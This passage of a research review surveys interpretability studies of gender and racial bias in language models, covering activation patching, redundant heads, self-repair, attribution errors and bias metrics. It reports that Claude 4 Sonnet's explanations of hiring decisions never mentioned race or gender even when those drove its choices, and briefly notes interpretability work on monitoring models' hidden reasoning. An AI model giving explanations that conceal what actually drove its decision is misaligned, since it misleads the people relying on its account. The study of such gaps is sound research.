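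Two studies of race used opposite interventions, and both reduced the bias they measured. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. When the prompt included an instruction not to discriminate and little other context, the four open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than about two percentage points.

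That result did not hold with more realistic prompts. Adding a description of the employer, such as Meta's public statement of its culture, produced gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the statement's language about diversity made little difference. Three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models explained their decision, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed.

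The internal evidence covers only the open models. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, Karvonen and Marks found the direction $u$ along which activations differ most clearly between two groups on average, and the midpoint $b$ between the groups. They then changed every activation $v$, at every token and layer, to

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If the two groups average 1 and 5 along the direction, every activation gets the value 3, and the rest of the activation stays the same. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network.

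This is good evidence that the decisions depended on information about race and gender that the models had inferred. It doesn't show where in the model this happens, because the edit applies everywhere. The edit also seems to do more than remove the gap. In Gemma-3 12B, the average interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Raising a disadvantaged group by 12 points would raise the average by only about 6, so the edit must have changed other decisions too. The same model lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, though two of the other models lost less than half a point.

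Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that some models need to be more aware of race. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and safe. In explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed that "black" goes with words like "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to assign "black" and "white" to such words. Alignment lowered explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

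Much of the implicit bias may be about colours rather than race. When Sun and colleagues stated in the prompt that the words were colours, the aligned model scored 93.6%, almost the same as before. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it scored 38.5%, leaning in the opposite direction. They count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, but a test with unambiguous names would have led to a different conclusion about the model.

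For the internal evidence, the researchers switched to the 8B version and copied its activations for "black" and "white" into a prompt asking whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model shifted the answer towards colour, while those from the unaligned model did not strongly favour either meaning. This supports their claim that alignment makes the model less likely to treat the words as racial.

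They then replaced the activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white", and implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to read the words as racial lowered it to 42.4%. Sun and colleagues believe that recognising race triggers the model's safety training. But on this scale, any damage that makes the assignments more random also moves the score towards 50%. The injection worked best in early layers, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a change at "black" comes too late once attention heads have copied the information elsewhere. Injecting equally foreign activations unrelated to race would have been a useful control.

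The change of model also matters because the aligned 8B model showed explicit bias in 61.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The 8B model therefore lacked the contrast the study set out to explain, in which a model rejects stereotypes when asked directly but follows them otherwise.

### Do findings from short templates carry over?

The best evidence that biases in short completions carry over to chat models concerns the models' answers. Sivakumar and colleagues compared how four instruction-tuned models continued WinoBias sentences with how they answered multiple-choice questions about the same sentences. Across 40 occupations, the gender biases in the two tasks had a correlation of at least 0.94. For Mistral-7B and Falcon-40B, the biases before and after instruction tuning had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. If a model associates an occupation with women in a short completion,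 a chat model will probably make the same association when it answers a similar question.

The correlation measures how closely the pattern of biases across occupations matches, not how large the biases are. If prompting halved every bias, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points with direct questions, while the correlation stayed at 0.94. The correlation was also weaker for some other groups, at only 0.42 for nationality in Llama 3 8B. In the hiring results, the gaps favoured women for technical jobs, the reverse of what a model's stereotypes about occupations would suggest, which shows that a simple test can miss a bias.

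There is much less evidence about the components. Sivakumar and colleagues counted how often each of Mistral-7B's 1,024 attention heads gave its largest weight to a link between an occupation and a pronoun, with and without an instruction before the sentence. The counts for the three most active heads differed by about 0.12, and the other counts hardly differed. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that this stability may explain why the biases persist.

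Some of that stability is to be expected. The sentence was the same in both conditions, and in a decoder-only model, answer options placed after it cannot affect attention within it. A head that rarely links the two words will also show almost no difference, whatever it does for the answer. Replacing the outputs of the ten most biased heads with their averages reduced the bias from 34.1 to 27.0 points, but replacing twenty reduced it only to 31.0. The researchers tried this only on sentence completions and did not compare it with random heads, so it doesn't show that the same heads produce biased answers to questions. (The paper also lists identical results for Mistral and Llama 3 8B with direct questions in all eight columns, which is probably a copying error.)

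An exploratory analysis by Karvonen and Marks suggests that methods designed for short prompts may miss components when a model reasons. They estimated which features affected the final yes or no, using a gradient method similar to edge attribution patching. When the model explained its decision first, starting the gradient calculation from the final output was less effective at finding features related to race and gender than starting it from a layer about 70% of the way through the network. They tested few models and warn that they had many ways to analyse the data.

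The hiring intervention is the clearest case of an internal finding that carried over, since directions from invented scenarios also worked on real résumés. But those scenarios already involved decisions about people, and the intervention changed activations throughout the network. None of these six studies tested whether heads, neurons or edges found with a prompt like "The nurse said that" also produce a chat model's biased answers.

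## What interventions on components can establish

Suppose a researcher replaces one head's output during the run on "The nurse said that", and the preference for "she" shrinks. The experiment shows only that this replacement, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, altered the bias measure. Concluding that the head produces the bias requires further assumptions about what other components do, whether the patched model still works normally, and whether another explanation fits the result. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, even for the prompts on which the researcher found the head.

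### When either of two heads is enough

In a hypothetical model, attention heads A and B both respond to "nurse" by sending a signal for "she". The model's preference for "she", measured as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", is 2 if at least one head is on and 0 if both are off.

| Head A | Head B | Preference for "she" |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 |
| off | on | 2 |
| on | off | 2 |
| off | off | 0 |

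Suppose a model has a 2-point preference for a biased completion, and either of two attention heads, A and B, can produce all of it alone. Switching off one head at a time has no effect, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters, but switching off both removes the whole preference. If both heads start switched off, restoring either one brings back the full 2 points. The separate effects of A and B therefore add up to 0 when each is switched off alone and 4 when each is restored alone.

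Shapley values average each head's contribution over the possible orders, which gives 1 point to A and 1 to B. The total is now right, but two heads that each added 1 point independently would get the same scores. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to test each head alone and both together.

Automated searches have the same difficulty. ACDC tests connections one after another. If it tested A first, it would discard A because removing it changes nothing, then keep B because B has become essential. It would keep A instead if it tested B first. Edge attribution patching could miss both, since a small change to either signal leaves the preference at 2, so the gradient is close to zero.

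### Components that compensate

In this example both heads are always active. A model can also contain a backup that contributes little until something else fails. *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes such a case in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that ask for facts. It measures each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the most likely next word, and how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be at least as large because a replacement can also disrupt later layers.

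In their examples, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more than usual, which made up for part of the lost contribution. Some later feed-forward networks, which normally lower the likely word's logit, also lowered it less. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, so it had not learned to compensate by being trained with parts missing.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for the same effect in single attention heads of Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of text. It defines self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution to a logit that the model recovers when the head is removed. If a head contributes 1.0 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6, the self-repair is 0.4. Many heads showed some self-repair, though it was imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, where no later attention head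 or feed-forward network could respond and only the final rescaling could compensate.

A small effect after switching off a head is weak evidence that the head does little in an ordinary run, because other components can compensate for its absence. Explaining why the model wrote "she" requires knowing what the head contributed when nothing was missing, while the effect after compensation matters to someone who plans to debias the model by removing the head.

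### Interactions that single patches miss

Testing two heads together matters even when neither is a backup for the other. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) worked out what researchers can miss by patching one component at a time. Suppose the number $a$ summarises the output of head A, and $b$ summarises the output of a later head B. A hypothesis about the mechanism is then a formula that predicts the bias measure from $a$ and $b$.

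Single patches test this formula at only some combinations of $a$ and $b$. Patching B leaves $a$ at its original value. Patching A makes head B recompute its output, so $b$ changes with $a$. If $b$ depends linearly on $a$, every tested combination lies on one of two lines that cross at the original run. Two formulas that agree on those lines fit all the data equally well, even if they make opposite predictions about patching both heads at once.

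If the formula is cubic, we can count the quantities that the experiments leave undetermined. With two heads, it has ten possible terms: a constant, $a$, $b$, $a^2$, $ab$, $b^2$, $a^3$, $a^2b$, $ab^2$ and $b^3$. A cubic on a line has four coefficients, and the two lines share a point, so the experiments determine at most 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 quantities. The other three, or 30.0%, remain undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 terms and five lines, which determine 16 quantities and leave 40, or 71.4%, undetermined.

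These percentages apply to straight-line connections. They don't measure the share of real interactions that patching misses, because a connection through a softmax leaves no such interaction completely hidden. Kadu and colleagues also examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. Single patches always gave some information about every cubic formula, but often only a little. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together.

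They propose a direct test that needs four measurements:

$$T = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0$$

Here $Y_0$ is the original result, $Y_{AB}$ is the result with both heads replaced, and $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the results with one head replaced and the other held at its original output. If the two effects add up, $T$ is zero. For the redundant heads in the table, $T$ is 0 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −2, equal in size to the whole preference.

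Kadu and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying who receives something, in which late heads copy a name to the output and earlier heads steer them away from the wrong one. Across 31 runs on pairs drawn from seven heads, changing an earlier head altered the late head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. So in this circuit, a researcher could usually measure a late head's effect once and reuse the number. Individual cases varied more, with the largest change in a run typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both preregistered size limits, but a planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive, and the researchers call the finding exploratory.

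The result doesn't contradict the work on self-repair, because Kadu and colleagues set the late head's output by hand, so it could not compensate. The result also doesn't show whether heads that carry a gender stereotype combine as neatly as heads that copy names.

### Activations the model would not normally produce

During a patched run, one head produces the output it would give for "man" while the rest of the model is still processing "nurse". That combination may never occur with an ordinary prompt, and setting an output to zero can take the model even further from normal. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites work by Grant and others showing that interventions can push activations outside their usual range and activate hidden pathways. The broken text that Alam found after switching off heads is an obvious warning sign, but a model can also stay fluent while doing something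 it would never otherwise do.

Some studies check whether the activations they alter remain realistic. Zhao and colleagues, studying models that answer questions about images, blended activations from two prompts and cited a cosine similarity of at least 0.9984, or an angle of at most about three degrees, as evidence that the blended activations were realistic. But prompts that differ only in a gender word may produce activations that are nearly as similar, so a small angle can't show that the part relevant to gender is realistic.

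The risk is better understood for patches that replace only one direction of a component's activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output through a "dormant" pathway, one the model doesn't use on either prompt. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{nurse}} + (p_{\text{man}} - p_{\text{nurse}})\,v$$

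where $p$ is the length of each activation's projection onto $v$.

Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for "nurse" and −1 for "man", but later layers don't use it. The second can change the pronoun, but it is 0 for both prompts. Patching the whole activation turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0) and has no effect on the output. Patching only along the diagonal direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the projection from about 0.71 to −0.71, so the patched activation is (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). This changes the second coordinate and therefore the pronoun. A researcher could easily conclude that this direction represents gender, although the component has no influence on the pronoun on these prompts.

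Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where the model must work out who receives something. One direction in a feed-forward layer appeared to encode the order of the names, even though earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect similar directions in every feed-forward layer between two communicating components. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, so patching a single direction can work. Another group disputes their interpretation of dormant pathways.

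Tanyel and Ayvaz explain more generally how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. If you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole activation. So one part can have an effect of 3 while the whole has an effect of 1, if the rest has an effect of −2. Methods that train a direction to change the output as much as possible tend to find such parts. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way had three times the effect of replacing the entire prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole, most of the excess disappeared.

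The same arithmetic explains how ten heads in Vig and colleagues' study could match the effect of all 144, since the contributions of the other 134 roughly cancelled out. Karvonen and Marks's race and gender directions are less likely to exaggerate an effect, because they were computed from average differences between groups rather than found by searching for a large effect.

### When a gradient replaces the patch

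Many studies of bias circuits estimate effects from gradients, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far such estimates can be from the truth for single components. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the estimate is the gradient of the output measure times $\delta$, and the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

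The matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mostly from the network downstream of the patched neuron, rather than from the curve of the neuron's own activation function. That curve was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered (r = 0.04), and using it as a correction produced errors above 750%.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The correction estimates the missing term in five steps. "Names" is the task of working out who receives something.

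| Model | Task | Gradient estimate | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | names | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | names | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | facts | 60.8% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well on the names task in these models but hardly helps with facts. Linking "nurse" to "she" may be more like recalling a fact than copying a name. If so, gradient-based searches would be less reliable for studying that link. However, the factual prompts had a random word swapped in, which is a much cruder change than the one in a minimal pair.

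A large error doesn't always spoil the ranking. On the names task in GPT-2, gradients recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads. But they underestimated the effect of one known member of the circuit by a factor of 4.4, placing it 27th instead of 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also provide a score for identifying doubtful estimates, so researchers can check those components more carefully. Chandna and colleagues ranked edges by uncorrected gradients, as did Prama and colleagues, which is one more reason to treat their lists of important layers with caution.

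### Different explanations that fit equally well

Even perfect measurements may not identify a single circuit. In the example with two redundant heads, the circuits containing only A, only B, and both heads all have a faithfulness of 1, so faithfulness alone gives no grounds for choosing among them. Removing each circuit from the full model gives more information, because the preference survives the loss of either head but not of both.

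Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks that computed simple logical functions and were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. More than one circuit reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed more than one interpretation. Several different algorithms passed the causal tests for matching the network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. These networks are far simpler than GPT-2, but a larger model has many more candidate explanations, too many to list.

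An explanation can also look plausible when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights.

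A search for bias heads can lead to the same mistake. If a researcher tests all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B at the usual 5% significance level, about 51 will appear significant by chance even if none has any effect. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against a specific alternative. Vig and colleagues ran one such test, using a random copy of GPT-2 small for comparison.

### Does finding a component show where to intervene?

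Even if a component does carry a bias, it may not be the best place to remove it. Research on factual knowledge gave an early reason to think so. One influential method used a form of patching to find where a model stores a fact, such as a landmark's location, and then edited the weights there to change the fact. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and other researchers found in 2023 that the edit could also work in places where the model supposedly didn't store the fact.

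The form of the edit makes this less mysterious. It changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two vectors, so that an input $x$ now produces

$$Wx + (k \cdot x)\,u$$

If $k$ matches the model's representation of "nurse" and $u$ favours "he", the layer will push the output towards "he" whenever "nurse" appears. This can work in any layer that receives the information about "nurse" and can influence the pronoun, even if that layer didn't contribute to the original preference. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is nearly equivalent to patching one direction, so it can also work through a dormant pathway. They also note that editing a fact often fails to change related facts. An edit that fixes "nurse" might similarly leave "midwife" unchanged.

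The clearest direct comparison for bias comes from Zhao and colleagues, who report a weak correlation of 0.33 for six layers of one image-and-text model. To reduce the bias, they scaled some of a layer's feed-forward weights to 70% of their normal size.

| Layer | Size of indirect effect | Reported reduction in bias |
|---|---|---|
| Language 0 | 0.0384 | 0.043 |
| Language 16 | 0.0685 | 0.003 |
| Language 31 | 0.0755 | 0.182 |
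| Vision 0 | 0.0390 | 0.183 |
| Vision 15 | 0.0404 | 0.160 |
| Vision 23 | 0.0400 | 0.161 |

In these figures, the sizes of the indirect effects and the reductions correlate at about −0.18, not 0.33, so layers with larger effects had slightly smaller reductions. With six layers, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

The last column is also a doubtful measure of bias. It gives the model's average probability of answering "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, yet the paper counts a rise as an improvement. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that weakening the vision layers may simply damage the model's ability to process images, which would make it answer "no" by default. Patching replaces a layer's activations, while the other intervention shrinks its weights, so a layer could matter a great deal for the first and little for the second without any error in the patching.

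Studies of language models also suggest, without settling the matter, that locating a component does not establish that changing it will reduce bias. Retraining the heads that Chintam and colleagues had located worked better than retraining random heads on CrowS-Pairs, but not on WinoBias. In the study of "self-debiasing neurons", retraining neurons with large weights instead worked about as well on ordinary questions. A researcher who wants to reduce bias therefore has to test the proposed change itself and compare it with the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen components.

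### How far complete explanations have got

One response to all these problems is to aim for a full account of the network, including its backups and interactions. Researchers have managed this only for tiny models, far smaller than GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. The Alignment Research Center trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters on algorithmic tasks. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reports that the largest one the group more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The group could not fully understand the next largest one it studied in depth, which has 432.

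Cammarata is more hopeful, and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, the parts would be easier to name, but researchers would still have to work out how they combine, which is the difficulty with the two redundant heads.

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey attributes the change to the needs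 of current safety work, including the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision.

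## What tracing inside a model leaves unexplained about social bias

Even a complete and correct trace of how a model completes "The nurse said that" would explain only the quantity being traced, such as the ratio of "he" to "she". It wouldn't show whether that ratio measures a harm, or how the model learned to associate nurses with a gender during training. And for many of the most widely used models, researchers outside the company that built the model can't run the trace.

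### From a preference to a harm

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems. They found that the papers' motivations were often vague and that their measures matched those motivations poorly. They asked researchers to spell out which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

The harm done by completing the nurse prompt with "she" depends on who uses the completion, but the trace from "nurse" to "she" would be the same in each case. If a hospital drafts letters with the model, a male nurse may read "she" about himself. If an employer ranks applicants with it, the harm would be a lost job, which the pronoun ratio may not predict. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, the gaps favoured women even for technical jobs.

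The test sets also have problems. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four of them (StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender) with methods social scientists use to check whether a test measures what it should. It found that such tests often lack a clear account of what they measure and rest on unstated assumptions.

Tracing can misidentify a component that favours common phrases as a source of social bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence in which Italy is known for being full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. A model that prefers "lazy" counts as stereotyping, but it might prefer "lazy" for any country because "lazy people" is probably the more common phrase. Yahia and colleagues partly deal with this by adding random noise to the embedding of "Italy" and measuring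 how much of the preference disappears.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) quotes an ambiguous sentence from WinoBias: "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Either person could dislike the design, but the scoring accepts only one of them as "she".

Small changes in wording can also alter a conclusion. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher models, reports that the association between gender and occupation fell slightly with model size when the template contained "was", but not when it contained "is". The association was also much weaker when measured with only the words "male" and "female" instead of a longer list of gendered words.

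### Even odds or the odds in the workforce?

The ratio treats equal probabilities of "he" and "she" as unbiased, a standard usually called parity. Under the alternative, calibration, the probabilities should match the shares of men and women in the occupation. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) cites US labour statistics in which women hold 87.3% of nursing jobs. GPT-2 gives "she" 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after the nurse prompt, so "she" gets 87.8% of their combined probability. The field's best-known example of a biased completion is therefore almost perfectly calibrated, although this may be a coincidence.

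If $m$ and $w$ are the shares of men and women in the occupation, the two measures are

$$b_{\text{parity}} = \log\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}, \qquad b_{\text{calibration}} = \log\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} - \log\frac{m}{w}$$

For the nurse prompt, the bias score is about −1.98 under parity and −0.05 under calibration. The two scores differ by a term that doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts the result of a clean run from that of a patched one. Every component therefore has exactly the same effect on both scores. If removing a head adds 0.5 to the log ratio, the model becomes less biased by the parity standard but more biased by the calibration standard, and tracing can't determine which standard is right.

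The case for parity begins with the sentence being about one person. We can't determine this nurse's gender from the makeup of the workforce. A program that always picks the more likely word would also write "she" for every nurse, even if the model's probabilities matched workforce shares. Those shares differ between countries and decades, and they partly reflect past exclusion, which a model may help to preserve by copying them. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, use US labour statistics as a reference point but say that models need not match them.

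Calibration, or matching real-world proportions, makes the most sense when the output describes a population. If a user asks for a thousand realistic profiles of American construction workers, of whom 4.7% are women, an even split would be false and would hide an imbalance the user may want to study. The right standard therefore seems to depend on the task. For a single person of unstated gender, a neutral word is often better than a guess based on either real proportions or an even split.

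The choice between parity and calibration can determine whether a change counts as an increase or a decrease in bias. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) generated over 3 million texts about 220 occupations with three versions of OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and measured how far the share of texts about women was from one half. The average distance was 0.35 for the base model, 0.21 after training on example answers and 0.25 after further training on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. For healthcare support jobs, however, the distance rose from 0.02 to 0.37. By parity, training made the model far more biased about these jobs, but by calibration the same change may be an improvement, because women hold most of them in the United States.

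### Beyond "he", "she" and English

A two-way measure also leaves out people whom neither "he" nor "she" fits. Gadhia and colleagues use two genders because the labour statistics do, and acknowledge that their results don't cover non-binary people or newer pronouns. They exclude stories in which a classifier found no gender, and Thaler and colleagues discard texts with no gendered words. Excluding neutral texts can distort the result even for men and women. Suppose a model used to write 50 texts about women and 50 about men, and now writes 90 neutral texts, 9 about women and 1 about a man. Its score rises from 50% to 90% female, although it now assigns a gender much less often.

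Patching has the same limitation. Chintam and colleagues combined 17 English templates with 299 professions and always used "man" or "woman" as the replacement. A measure based on the difference between the logits of "he" and "she" would miss the effect of a head that raised the logit of "they" without changing that difference. Adding "they" to the measure helps only partly because "they" can also refer to several people, the problem that Vig and colleagues ran into.

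Some languages have no gendered pronouns to trace. *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (Nemani, Joel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of translating "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Hungarian and back, which produced "She is a nurse. He is a doctor." Hungarian uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so the stereotype became visible only in the translation back into English.

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a version of BBQ in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, covering six categories, including age and disability. Probes worked best in the middle layers, whereas a gradient estimate of each layer's influence on the answer peaked in the last layer. The two peaks were 36% to 53% of the network's depth apart. Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that a stereotype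 is easiest to read well before the layer where it most affects the output.

Both peaks have simpler explanations. The probe had to distinguish correct answers from stereotypical ones, and the passage always contradicted the stereotypical answer, so the probe could succeed by detecting the contradiction. The influence estimate covers the whole residual stream. If it used only the last position, the peak should come late because information arrives there gradually. If it used every position, it has the same problem as Van Koevering and Field's patches, and the peak would come from errors in the estimate.

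They then switched off autoencoder features one at a time and measured bias on SHADES, a multilingual test of stereotypes. They counted a feature as consistent if the standard deviation of its effects was less than half their average size. Depending on the set of autoencoders, 6% to 18% of features were consistent across languages, but none were consistent across social categories. The second result follows partly from their method, since they had chosen each feature for its response to one category. The direction of the effect also varied. For disability, switching features off raised the bias score by 0.280 on average with one set of autoencoders and lowered it by 0.090 with another set in a different model.

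The study treats each category separately and doesn't examine combinations such as age and gender. Single-category tests can completely miss bias that depends on a combination. Suppose a model rates white men and Black women at 8, and white women and Black men at 4. Men, women, white people and Black people would all average 6, so there would be no gender gap or race gap to trace to the model's components.

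### When the association appears

Researchers can study how training produced an association by testing checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) did this for an LSTM, an older kind of language model, and compared the amount of gender information in a single unit with the amount in all the other units as training went on.

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, mainly with StereoSet and a revised CrowS-Pairs. In OLMo 2 1B, bias scores rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pre-training, and then stayed fairly stable. General language ability improved quickly over the same period.

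They also compared each model's preferences with its training text, using a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If "Italy" has a higher value with "lazy" than with "diligent", the training text favours the stereotype. Models tended to favour the stereotype more strongly where their training text did. This correlation was absent at the start of training but consistently significant from step 2,000, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length.

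The mix of training text mattered less predictably. A model trained on only the first of two text collections scored 60.97% on StereoSet, one trained on only the second scored 61.92%, and one trained on a blend with three-quarters from the second scored 63.49%. Yahia and colleagues interpret this as an effect of mixing that isn't proportional to the amount of each collection. The pattern could easily be noise, because they tested only one model per blend. Among ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting point, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, so two such models would typically differ by about 1.2 points even with the same training text.

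To test how later training affects the mechanism, they patched activations between the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. An activation from one version restored the bias in the other about as well as the other's own activation did. The layers that mattered were also similar, but this is weaker evidence because the architecture largely determines when information leaves a word's position. By contrast, the edge rankings changed greatly when researchers retrained Llama-2, perhaps because rankings of single connections are less stable than whole activations.

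Yahia and colleagues show that ordinary instruction tuning leaves these preferences mostly in place. Their tests don't show that training designed to remove the preferences would fail, so their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training goes too far.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues found a similar continuity in models that answer questions about images. They generated over 800 pictures of people at work whose gender was not visible, and asked four models to guess each person's gender. The models called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of cases, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. To see what the models represented internally, the researchers took the vector for each image patch, found the 20 closest words in a list of masculine and feminine terms, and calculated the balance between the two. For several occupations, including hairdresser and florist, this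 score leaned female in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the last layers.

The same decline appeared in a milder form in the base version of one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which suggests that pre-training created the pattern and tuning amplified it. However, this is only one pair of models, and the decline may not explain the answers. As with "nurse" in GPT-2, a change at an image patch in the last layer comes too late to affect the next word, so the loss of the female signal there can't turn the answer to "male". The causal tests concerned the middle layers, where removing a gender direction made "female" answers rarer.

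Other work suggests that tuning can change behaviour considerably. Gadhia and colleagues asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B for short stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's characters were female, the last figure would mean that 76% were female after reinforcement learning.

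The rise from one tuned version to the next is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The comparison with the base model also mixes the effect of tuning with that of the prompt format, since the base model had to continue a first-person description while the tuned versions received instructions. The training examples don't obviously explain the rise, since feminine words were only 7.7% more common than masculine ones and most mentions of the 15 occupations were of men.

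These results are compatible with the stable scores Yahia and colleagues report. If tuning makes "she" more likely by the same amount on the log scale after every occupation, it strengthens the stereotype for nurses and weakens it for mechanics. The average stereotype score could then stay the same while the stories change noticeably.

### Which texts are responsible

Checkpoints show when a preference appears, and word counts show which texts might explain it. Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether those texts cause the preference by editing them and resuming training from early checkpoints of OLMo 2. In the documents the models would see next that mentioned a stereotyped profession, they replaced the stereotypical pronouns, so that "he" became "she" in documents about mostly male jobs. They trained the 1B model on the altered text for 500 steps and the 7B model for 150.

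In both models, this narrowed the gap in WinoBias accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the models on the original text. They ran everything three times because even identical training runs gave different results. This experiment is better evidence about causes than any correlation with word counts.

However, the method changed pronouns throughout a document whether or not they referred to the professional, so a text about a mechanic and his father could now call the father "she". WinoBias wouldn't detect this damage, much as StereoSet didn't detect the loss of factual gender in GKnow. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) reports that extra training on only the gender-swapped sentences sometimes reversed BERT's correlation between gender and profession.

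Co-occurrence may not be the whole cause either. In a parallel experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues removed the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", just before the model would have learned it. Accuracy fell, but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a simple baseline. Earlier documents or indirect links between texts may account for the remaining accuracy.

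Gradient methods promise to find the responsible texts without retraining. One of them, TracIn, which *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) takes as representative, adds up a product of gradients over checkpoints $t$:

$$\text{influence}(z, q) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L_t(z) \cdot \nabla L_t(q)$$

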